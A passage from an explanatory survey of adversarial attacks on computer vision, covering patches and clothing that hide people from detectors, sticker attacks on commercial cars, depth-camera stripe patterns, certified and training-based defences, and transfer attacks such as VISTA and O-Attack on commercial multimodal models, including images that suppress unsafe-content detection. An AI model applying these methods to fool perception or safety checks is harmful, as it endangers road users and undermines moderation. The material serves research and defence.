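The toaster sticker and PatchAttack fool classifiers, but surveillance cameras and driver-assistance systems use detectors. The stop signs altered by Eykholt and colleagues had not fooled detectors, so attackers needed a different objective.

### Making an object vanish

A typical detector proposes many candidate boxes and scores each one on how likely it is to contain an object such as a person. It discards boxes that score below a threshold. Where several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the highest-scoring one.

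The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) distinguishes attacks that hide an object, invent one or change its label. To hide a person, the attacker has to suppress every box around them. Suppose four boxes score 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector reports the first box and drops the others as duplicates or as too weak. If a patch lowers the first score to 0.10, the detector simply reports the second box. An attack can deal with this by minimising the highest score of any box:

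$$\min_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\max_i \ s_i\left(A(p, x, l, t)\right)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of box $i$, and $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into a photograph as in the 2017 attack. Once the highest score has dropped far enough, another box has the highest score, and the next steps lower that one. Making the detector report an object that isn't there is easier, because only one box has to score above the threshold.

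Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, credit Thys and colleagues (2019) with the first printable patch that hides people from a detector. Later attackers put such patterns on clothes. Fabric creases, so Kaidi Xu and colleagues tracked how a T-shirt deforms as its wearer moves and applied the same deformations to their candidate patterns. The AdvTexture attack repeats its pattern across a whole outfit so that it works from many angles, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage.

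Li and colleagues retested three of these attacks on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They used a measure called AP50, which combines the share of people the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right. A perfect detector scores 100%. A box counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Attack | AP50 without the attack | AP50 under attack |
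|---|---|---|
| Patch on each person (2019) | 96.2% | 37.3% |
| AdvTexture clothing (2022) | 86.4% | 0.2% |
| AdvCaT clothing (2023) | 86.4% | 0.3% |

These were white-box attacks on digital images, and the people in the adversarial clothes were computer renderings in front of photographed backgrounds. Li and colleagues note that attacks typically succeed less often in the physical world. The effect of the patch varied widely between detectors. Under the same kind of attack, AP50 was 53.9% for FCOS and 2.4% for DN-DETR.

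### Do the attacks work on cars that people can buy?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the perception system of a commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how far such results generalise, using four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All four came from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, and the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the models.

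They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, including Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, and made a version of each using two surrogate models, Faster R-CNN and a version of YOLO. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs and drove towards them at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs. Both involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised altered speed-limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against models the attacker could not see. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it fooled none of these four. The rebuilt attacks are unlikely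 to have failed because they were poor copies, since they did about as well as the originals, or better, when Wang and colleagues repeated the original tests.

They suspected that the cars' memory was partly responsible. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had remembered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that invents a sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$, the chances over the whole approach are

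$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

With five moments and a 50% chance at each, hiding works 3.1% of the time and inventing 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to reassess white-box attacks on open detectors. Eykholt and colleagues' method hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate over a vehicle's whole approach to the sign was 6.6%. For a method called SIB, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. When SIB was used to make detectors see signs that weren't there, the success rate was 87.6%.

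The formulas treat the moments as independent, which is doubtful. Light that is bad for the attack at one moment is probably bad at the next, so the chance of hiding the sign throughout would be closer to the single-frame rate. Memory also explains the results from the cars rather poorly, since the only car the attacks fooled remembers signs, and the only car that doesn't remember them resisted every attack. Poor transfer from the surrogates probably mattered at least as much as memory.

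Success rates on open detectors are therefore a poor guide to how well attacks work on cars on sale, although one popular car model was reliably vulnerable. Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs on the cars, not the attacks that their own analysis rates as easier.

### A wrapped car and a licence-plate camera

The evidence for claims about surveillance cameras is weaker. In August 2026 the security professional Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a printed pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose licence-plate readers are common in the United States. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." The security company Bitdefender writes that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, and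 that Swearingen had difficulty with the wheels.

Swearingen also told reporters that his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he has tried. According to TechSpot, these include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Defeating this software does not show that the patterns defeat the companies' products, which may use retrained detectors or add further checks. The live test covered only the Flock camera.

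Swearingen's method resembles PatchAttack. A program trained by reinforcement learning proposes a pattern, tests it against detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object. He says the program has run about 31 million tests so far. The result is plausible, since adversarial clothing can fool open detectors, but it rests on his own account of one car and one camera, and he gives no success rate.

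### Stripes that confuse depth cameras

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A near object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object that shifts by $d$ pixels is at a distance

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

The software finds $d$ by searching for the shift that best matches the two pictures. With lenses 14 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels means the object is 7 metres away.

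Suppose the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Shifts of 15 and 25 pixels match the stripes as well as a shift of 20 does, but they correspond to distances of 9.3 and 5.6 metres. The software has little basis for choosing among the three shifts.

A striped patch does not necessarily fool a stereo system, however. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) placed a small patch with a simple repeating pattern 7 metres away, and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres, probably because the patch's edges still matched in only one place. They therefore optimised the pattern's structure, including its intervals, and the resulting patches fooled two leading stereo networks, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and a commercial camera, the Intel RealSense.

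In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* announced related work by Sara Rampazzi's team and two universities in Japan. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's perception system judge part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team reports the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The announcement names no products and gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that the weakness is widespread but not any estimate of how often an attack would work.

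Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. To address the ambiguity in conventional algorithms, her team added software that recognises a repeating pattern and stops the system from settling on a wrong depth. The team also changed AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack in which someone with access to a camera scratches its lens to change the estimated depth. The attack worked on a commercial stereo camera even when only one of the two lenses was scratched. Adversarial training failed to stop it, because attackers could optimise a new scratch against the retrained model. Software that removes lens flare reduced the error but risked deleting real parts of the scene.

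### Finding and erasing the patch

Because a patch has to be conspicuous to the network, a defender can try to find it and remove it before the detector runs. Such a defence works in three steps:

1. Look for a region that seems unnatural. A method called LGS looks for sharp local changes in brightness, Jedi for areas with unusually high entropy (a measure of disorder), and SAC uses a network trained to mark patches.
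2. Blank out, smooth or fill in that region.
3. Run the ordinary detector on the cleaned picture.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker treats all three steps as a single model and optimises the patch through it, so that the search misses the patch and the detector still fails. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018 with BPDA.

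Clothing poses a further problem because an outfit covers most of the body. A defence that correctly found and erased the whole pattern would erase most of the person too.

### Training on patches

Li and colleagues' method, PBCAT, instead extends adversarial training to detectors and patches. Each training picture goes through these steps:

1. For each object, decide with a 50% chance whether to add a patch, and choose a random position near the middle of the object's box. The patch's side is about 28% of the box's diagonal, so on a square box it covers 16% of the area.
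2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and compute the gradient of the loss there. Keep the half of the squares where the gradient is largest on average, since changes there do the most damage.
3. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64 levels, and every pixel in the picture by up to 4, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Train the detector to give the correct boxes and labels for the altered picture.

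One backward pass supplies the slopes for both the pixels and the weights, which keeps the cost close to that of ordinary training.

Li and colleagues compared PBCAT with 12 other defences on Faster R-CNN, using white-box attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives AP50 for some of the defences.

| Defence | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
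| SAC | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| PatchZero, another eraser | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training on small changes only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Some erasing defences helped against the patch, but all failed against clothing. (SAC was the best of them against the patch according to the paper's text, but Jedi did better in its table.) Training on images with small changes worked far better against clothing, although none of those images contained a visible pattern.

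The small changes are essential to PBCAT as well. When Li and colleagues trained with square patches alone, AP50 was 35.4% against the patch and below 2% against both kinds of clothing, no better than with no defence. Adding the small changes raised the figures to 72.8%, 24.9% and 19.5%, and choosing the squares by gradient raised them again. Doubling the size of the training patches lowered AP50 against the patch from 78.3% to 63.4%, perhaps because the larger patches hid too much of each object for the detector to learn from.

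The effect of training on small changes depends on the detector, so it is not a safe substitute for PBCAT. With FCOS, it reduced AP50 under the patch attack from 53.9% to 29.9%, while PBCAT raised it to 58.0%.

PBCAT leaves the gradient intact, so an adaptive attack can target the trained detector directly, as in the table's last row. This still lowers its score by about 18 points with the patch and more than 30 with clothing. It did worse on a broader test with all 80 kinds of object in a standard dataset, where a 200-step attack with patches covering 1% to 5% of each object's box reduced its average AP50 to 37.8%. As with other adversarial training, there is no guarantee against a stronger attack.

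### Two rounds of masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size, whatever it contains, can change the classifier's answer on a particular picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced one that works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the picture with blank masks, large enough and close enough together that at least one of them hides the whole patch, though it is difficult to tell which one.

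For example, a picture of a dog might be 6 cells wide and 6 high, with a patch of 2 by 2 cells in the top right corner (rows 1–2, columns 5–6) that makes the network classify it as a cat. The defender knows the maximum size of the patch but not its position. Nine masks of 3 by 3 cells, placed at rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6 and at columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, are enough to ensure that at least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

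In the first round, the defender applies each mask in turn and records the network's answer:

| | Columns 1–3 | Columns 3–5 | Columns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rows 1–3** | cat | fox | dog |
| **Rows 3–5** | cat | cat | cat |
| **Rows 4–6** | cat | cat | cat |

Only the top right mask hides the whole patch. The mask to its left hides half of it, and the other half happens to produce "fox". If all nine answers had agreed, the defender would have accepted that answer and stopped. Because they disagree, the defender runs a second round for each answer that differs from the majority.

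To test "fox", the defender keeps the mask that produced it and adds each of the nine masks in turn as a second one. When the top right mask is added, it covers the patch and the network outputs "dog". Not all nine outputs are "fox", so the defender rejects that label. For "dog", the first mask already covers the patch, so all nine outputs are "dog" and the defender returns that label. If no minority label had passed this test, the defender would have returned the majority label, "cat".

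The proof needs one condition: on the clean picture, the network must answer correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Given that, the defence has three ways to return a wrong label, and each is impossible:

- All the first-round answers agree on a wrong label. This cannot happen, because one mask hides the patch, and the network then sees a clean masked picture and answers correctly.
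- A wrong minority answer passes the second round. This cannot happen, because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the correct label, which breaks the unanimity.
- The majority is wrong and the defence returns it by default. This cannot happen, because the correct label is then a minority answer. The mask that hides the patch produced it, so it passes the second round and the defence returns it.

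None of these steps depends on what the patch looks like, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing the weights or the defence.

To certify a test picture, the defender checks the network's answer for every pair of masks. Nine masks give 45 combinations, and the 36 masks that Xiang and colleagues normally used give 666. If the network gets any of them wrong, the picture has no guarantee, although an attack on it may still fail. The check needs the correct label, so nobody can certify a new picture taken by a camera. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures that pass.

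The figures below are for a vision transformer on ImageNet, which classifies 84.8% of pictures correctly without the defence.

| Largest square patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% | not given | 46.1% |
| 112 by 112 pixels, 25% | above 80% | 20.5% |

The best earlier certified defence reached 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Most competing defences limited how much of the image each part of the network received as input, which kept a patch's influence from spreading but also limited accuracy on clean images to about 55%.

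An attacker can get round PatchCleanser by breaking its assumptions with a larger patch, a long thin one or several at once. PatchAttack, for example, often used more than one. Defenders can widen the guarantee by using more kinds of masks, but certified accuracy then falls. On a sample of 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the picture but 49.8% for any rectangle of that area. For two 1% squares it was 45.8%, against 63.2% for a single 2% square.

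The defence is also slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per picture in its most accurate setting. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3% for a patch covering 2% of the picture.

### Can one round be enough?

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that a single round of masking gives a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. They arrange the masks so that, wherever a patch of the assumed size lies, exactly six of them hide it. If the classifier's answers for the masked images disagree, the defence returns a label that occurs exactly six times, assuming it came from the six masks that hid the patch. If no label occurs exactly six times, it returns the majority answer.

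This rule seems to be open to an attack. In a picture of a cat, the six masks that hide the patch produce "cat", but the attacker may influence the answer under every other mask. If the patch changes the answer to "dog" under exactly six of those masks and leaves it as "cat" under the rest, the rule returns "dog". PatchCleanser's second round would catch this, because adding a mask that hides the patch would bring back "cat". Making such a patch might be hard in practice, but a certificate has to hold against it. The theorems in the conference paper concern how many masks it takes to cover a patch, not whether this vote is safe. Until that is proved, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the more trustworthy figure.

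The saving in computation is doubtful too. Lyu and colleagues' own formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks per picture when the masks are 48 pixels wide and the patch is 32 pixels wide. PatchCleanser starts with 36 masks and needs 36 more for each minority prediction.

Both defences certify one label for a whole picture, so their guarantees don't cover the detectors in cars and surveillance cameras. According to Li and colleagues, existing certified methods for detectors withstand only very small changes and are slow to run.

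## 2021–2026: models that describe images in words

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A multimodal model such as GPT-5 takes a picture and a question and replies in sentences, so it has no list of class scores to attack. Attackers usually target the part of the model that turns the picture into numbers.

### From pixels to sentences

That part is an image encoder, and the best-known one belongs to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, moving each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Closeness here means cosine similarity:

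$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

CLIP can also work as a classifier. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an apple", and CLIP chooses the one most similar to the picture. It multiplies the similarities by about 100 before softmax. If "apple" has a similarity of 0.25 and "iPod" 0.20, the gap becomes 5, and "apple" gets a probability of 99.3% when these are the only two captions. An attacker therefore needs to shift the similarities by only a few hundredths to change the result.

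A typical multimodal model adds two parts to the image encoder, as Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) describe in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. A projection module converts the encoder's vectors into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer from them and the user's question. The language model receives no pixels, so if the encoder gives a picture of a tank the vectors of an ambulance, the answer will describe an ambulance. In the four open models they attacked, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the weights, so calculating gradients through it alone takes much less computing power than attacking the whole system.

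### A label on an apple

In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. Like the 2017 toaster sticker, the label is an adversarial patch, but an attacker can write it by hand without using gradients, queries or a surrogate model.

CLIP's training probably explains the weakness. Captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or book cover, so the written words help predict the caption. A person who reads the label "iPod" on an apple still knows it is an apple. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the attack from single words to written instructions placed on objects, and tests it on ten multimodal models.

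### Moving the vector

An attack on the pixels needs a new objective. The attacker chooses a target picture $x_t$ and looks for a small change to the original $x$ that brings the two vectors together:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \left[1 - \cos\left(E(x+\delta),\, E(x_t)\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $E$ is the encoder. With CLIP, the attacker can replace $E(x_t)$ with the vector of a caption, because CLIP maps images and text into the same vector space. For an untargeted attack, the attacker instead pushes the image's vector away from $E(x)$. The search uses the same small gradient steps as projected gradient descent.

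An attack can affect the answer even if it moves the picture's vector only part of the way to the target's. Suppose the original picture has the vector (1, 0) and the target (0, 1). An attacked picture at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.8 to the target and 0.6 to the original, and the answer may mix the two. For example, in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top.

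Zini and colleagues attacked only the encoder, with full access to its weights, and used squared distance instead of cosine similarity. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target photographs and used a separate language model to judge the resulting descriptions. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 0.05 is about 13 levels and a budget of 0.20 is 51.

| Model | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 | Untargeted, budget 0.05 |
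|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.15% | 45.91% | 99.79% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks. But the table shows that quadrupling the attacker's budget did not help at all. This is a reason to doubt the claim, because in the 2018 re-tests of defences the same pattern was a sign that the attack itself was flawed. A stronger attack might do much better.

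### Attacks on commercial models

Nobody outside the companies can compute gradients through GPT-5 or Claude, so attackers build the image on open encoders and rely on transfer. In October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reported success rates of up to 97% with a method called VISTA, in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*

VISTA first locates the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answers. It covers different areas with grey squares, sends a model three questions about each altered picture, and records how the answers change. It then concentrates the perturbation in the areas that mattered most, using gradients computed on eight open encoders. One version sends the questions to the model under attack, which takes 121 queries per picture. The other sends them to an open model, Qwen3-VL, and sends nothing to the target until the attack is finished.

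The researchers tested 100 pairs of pictures with a budget of 16/255. To score an attack, they had the target model describe both the attacked picture and the picture it was meant to resemble. GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.3 or more counted as success. The version with queries succeeded on 97% of pictures with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini-3.5-Flash and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without queries, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%.

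The threshold matters a great deal. These are the rates for the version with queries:

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The scoring instructions that Nie and colleagues used for the same kind of test define a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". The low threshold is still defensible, because three people who judged 300 answers without knowing the ratings counted 77.7% as successes by majority vote, against 79.3% by the 0.3 rule. The 97% is therefore best read as the share of pictures for which GPT-5's answer was broadly about the wrong scene. Details came across less often, with only 22% of GPT-5's answers matching all three keywords chosen for the target picture.

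Nie and colleagues' own attack, O-Attack, dates from September 2026 and sends no queries to the target. With the same budget but a stricter threshold of 0.5, it succeeded on an average of 77.1% of pictures across ten commercial models. They drew on 1,000 source pictures, ten times as many as the VISTA study. The two studies share one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both tried smaller budgets:

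| Budget | VISTA with queries, GPT-5 | VISTA with queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | O-Attack, GPT-5.4 | O-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 1% | not tested | not tested |
| 8/255 | 82% | 5% | 52% | 40% |
| 12/255 | not tested | not tested | 64% | 63% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 70% | 77.2% | 81.6% |
| *Threshold* | *0.3* | *0.3* | *0.5* | *0.5* |

It is uncertain whether O-Attack or VISTA works better on Claude, because no one has run both in the same test. O-Attack's reported success rate is much higher, at 81.6% against 31% with the same threshold and budget. But the two studies also disagree about an older method, M-Attack, which both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9% for it, while Nie and colleagues report 42.8% under a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold can only lower a success rate, so something else must differ between the studies,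 perhaps the pictures or the choice of encoders. VISTA's large lead over older methods on Claude is uncertain for the same reason. On GPT-5, VISTA had almost no lead, since M-Attack reached 96%.

Both headline results use twice the usual budget of 8/255, so the changes may be faintly visible.

Adversarial images can stop models from detecting unsafe content. Nie and colleagues asked two models whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. O-Attack cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. Attackers can also design images that make a model break its own safety rules. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies, 21 of which had this as their main aim.

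The rates above do not apply to the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released, including GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Results vary widely even among models of similar age. O-Attack succeeded on 92.0% of pictures with NEX N2 and 49.2% with Seed 2.0.

### Why does the attack reach models it has never used?

Attacks on encoders have an advantage over attacks on classifiers because they target the meaning an encoder assigns to an image. Encoders trained on similar captioned pictures should place similar scenes close together, even if their weights are completely different, so an attack on one may also work on another.

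Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned pictures to compare CLIP's image encoders with the encoders of two open multimodal models. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, is high when pictures that are close together in one network are also close together in another. The later layers of CLIP's encoders arranged the pictures much as the multimodal models' encoders did, and some layers before the last matched better than the last one. Earlier attacks had used only the last layer.

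O-Attack therefore compares vectors from several late layers. It also averages over random crops and several encoders, and penalises changes that work well on some of these and badly on others. Adding the late image layers to an otherwise identical version raised the average success rate on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%, which supports the explanation. The full attack reached 81.4% with three CLIP encoders and 60.0% with one. Nobody outside the companies can measure the layers of a closed model, so outsiders can only infer the similarity there from the attack's success.

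Encoders differ in which parts of a picture they rely on, and VISTA tries to correct for this with a map of important areas. Removing the map cut VISTA's success rate from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5.

When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations, they found recognisable outlines of the target scene. Some models described something similar. Gemini 3.1 called one attacked picture a "surreal, composite image" with a duck laid over a toy-like structure. At 16 levels, the attack may work partly by drawing a faint second picture over the first, which any good encoder would pick up. A faint copy of the target picture within the same budget would be a useful control, but neither study includes one among the attacks it compares.

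### Patches against multimodal models

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, an attack on models that return only text. The method divides a picture into 49 squares and blanks each in turn to find the one that changes the answer most. It fills that square with noise, tries many small random changes to the noise, and adjusts it in the average direction of those that brought the answer closer to the attacker's chosen text. If this isn't enough, it goes on to the next square, using up to four squares, about 8% of the picture.

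Ai and colleagues measured the similarity between the answer and the chosen text "Unknown". On LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, the similarity rose from 0.436 to 0.880 for questions about everyday photographs. Blanking squares without optimising them had little effect, so the noise itself mattered. But these scores are not success rates, and answers about unaltered pictures already scored between 0.37 and 0.52. The number of queries needed is also unclear. The paper reports 100 to 300 per picture, yet its stated settings of 100 steps with 200 random changes each would take 20,000 for a single square.

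HardPatch exists only in image files. Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, designed a patch for physical scenes that also needs no details of the model. They simulate how a patch's appearance varies in daily life, much as expectation over transformation does, and constrain its pattern to make it less conspicuous to defences. *PhysPatch* (2025) does the same for multimodal models that drive cars, choosing the patch's position and shape as well as its content so that someone could place it in a street. Zini and colleagues cite a driving attack that changed the vehicle's path in 70% of physical trials, but its designers computed gradients through the whole model. That result is weak evidence about attacks on closed systems, since printed attacks did poorly on the four commercial cars.

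### Filters, reasoning and robust encoders

The cheapest defence is to process the picture before the model receives it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried this on 50 attacked pictures, again counting a similarity of 0.3 as success:

| Processing | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Added random noise | 68% | 68% |
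| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

Compression had almost no effect on the attacks, and even the best filter left more than half of them working. The attacker had not prepared for any of these filters. An attacker who included them in the optimisation would probably do better, as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing.

Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably protect it from attack. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. The model reasons from what the encoder supplies, so longer reasoning may only produce a more careful argument about the wrong scene.

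A more basic remedy is to make the encoder itself robust. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues adapted adversarial training to CLIP, which has no class labels to train on. They trained a new encoder $E'$ to give an attacked picture the vector that the original encoder $E$ gives the clean one:

$$\min_{E'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|E'(x+\delta) - E(x)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

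Because the new vectors stay close to the old ones, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing multimodal model without retraining the language model.

They trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, while the attacks on commercial models use 16/255. Even without such a defence, VISTA at 4/255 succeeded on only 26% of pictures with GPT-5 and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the defence would have to work against budgets well above those used in training. As with robust classifiers, publishing such an encoder could also help attackers.

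## 2016–2026: attacks on models that generate images

A classifier makes an error when it assigns the wrong label, but many different pictures could satisfy the same request to an image generator, so researchers have had to choose what counts as a generator's error. For a model that compresses and rebuilds pictures, an error is a rebuilt picture that shows something different from the original. For an image-editing model, it is an edit that looks broken or loses the original subject. For a model that learns a person's face or a painter's style from a few examples, it is a failure to learn that face or style.

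People may want to alter their own pictures to cause the last two kinds of error, so that others can't edit or imitate them. Researchers call such a change a protective perturbation. It reverses the usual roles, because the image's owner runs the adversarial attack and the person using the generator tries to defeat it.

### Rebuilding the wrong picture

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called its latent representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number instead of a single value.

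Two teams attacked VAEs at about the same time. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, looked for a small distortion $d$ that would make the decoder rebuild an unrelated target picture. When they tried to bring the output itself closer to the target, it only became blurred. They therefore matched the latent representations instead:

$$\min_d \ \Delta\left(z_{\text{altered}},\, z_{\text{target}}\right) + C\,\|d\|$$

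Here Δ measures how far apart the two representations are, and $C$ sets how heavily the distortion counts. The formula has the same form as the one in the L-BFGS attack of 2013, which adjusted its constant until the label flipped. A reconstruction has no label change to mark success, so Tabacof and his co-authors tried 100 values of $C$ for each pair of pictures and plotted the results.

Distortions of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged. Beyond that size, moving a reconstruction closer to the target picture required a proportional increase in distortion. Classifiers' internal scores also shifted in proportion to the distortion, but softmax hides this when it converts the scores to probabilities. With two classes, moving the correct class's lead in score from 2 to −2 lowers its probability from 88% to 12%, so a steady change in the scores looks like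 a sudden collapse.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, described why someone might attack an image-generating model. In their hypothetical example, two people save bandwidth by sending each other only the latent representations of images. An attacker with a copy of their VAE posts an altered picture of a kitten. When the sender compresses and sends it, the receiver's decoder produces an image of a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

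They too compared attacks on the latent representation with attacks on the output. On photographs of house numbers, the latent attack made the model output convincing zeros for about 85 of 100 pictures, compared with only about 5 for the output attack. The two worked equally well on MNIST, and the output attack did slightly better on faces, so Tabacof and colleagues' failure with the output attack does not hold in general. The latent attack was much faster because it does not run the decoder. It took 242 seconds for 1,000 house numbers, compared with 895 for the output attack.

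These changes were noticeable. On MNIST, the latent attack altered pixel values by about 27 levels on average (root mean square). Of 12 altered house numbers in the paper, two looked like zeros to a person, and two more could be read either way. In such cases, the model partly reconstructed what the attack had added to the image.

### How a latent diffusion model works

Most open image generators since 2022 are latent diffusion models, and the best known is Stable Diffusion. It has three main parts:

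- **An image encoder**, with a matching decoder. Together they form a VAE. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder turns a 512-by-512 colour picture, or 786,432 numbers, into 16,384.
- **A denoiser**, a network that estimates how much noise a latent representation contains.
- **A text encoder**, which turns the user's prompt into vectors that steer the denoiser.

To train the denoiser, developers compress a picture to $z_0$, choose a random time step $t$ and add random noise $\epsilon$:

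$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so late steps are almost pure noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $z_t$ and $t$ and has to estimate $\epsilon$. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over pictures, time steps and noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right\|_2^2$$

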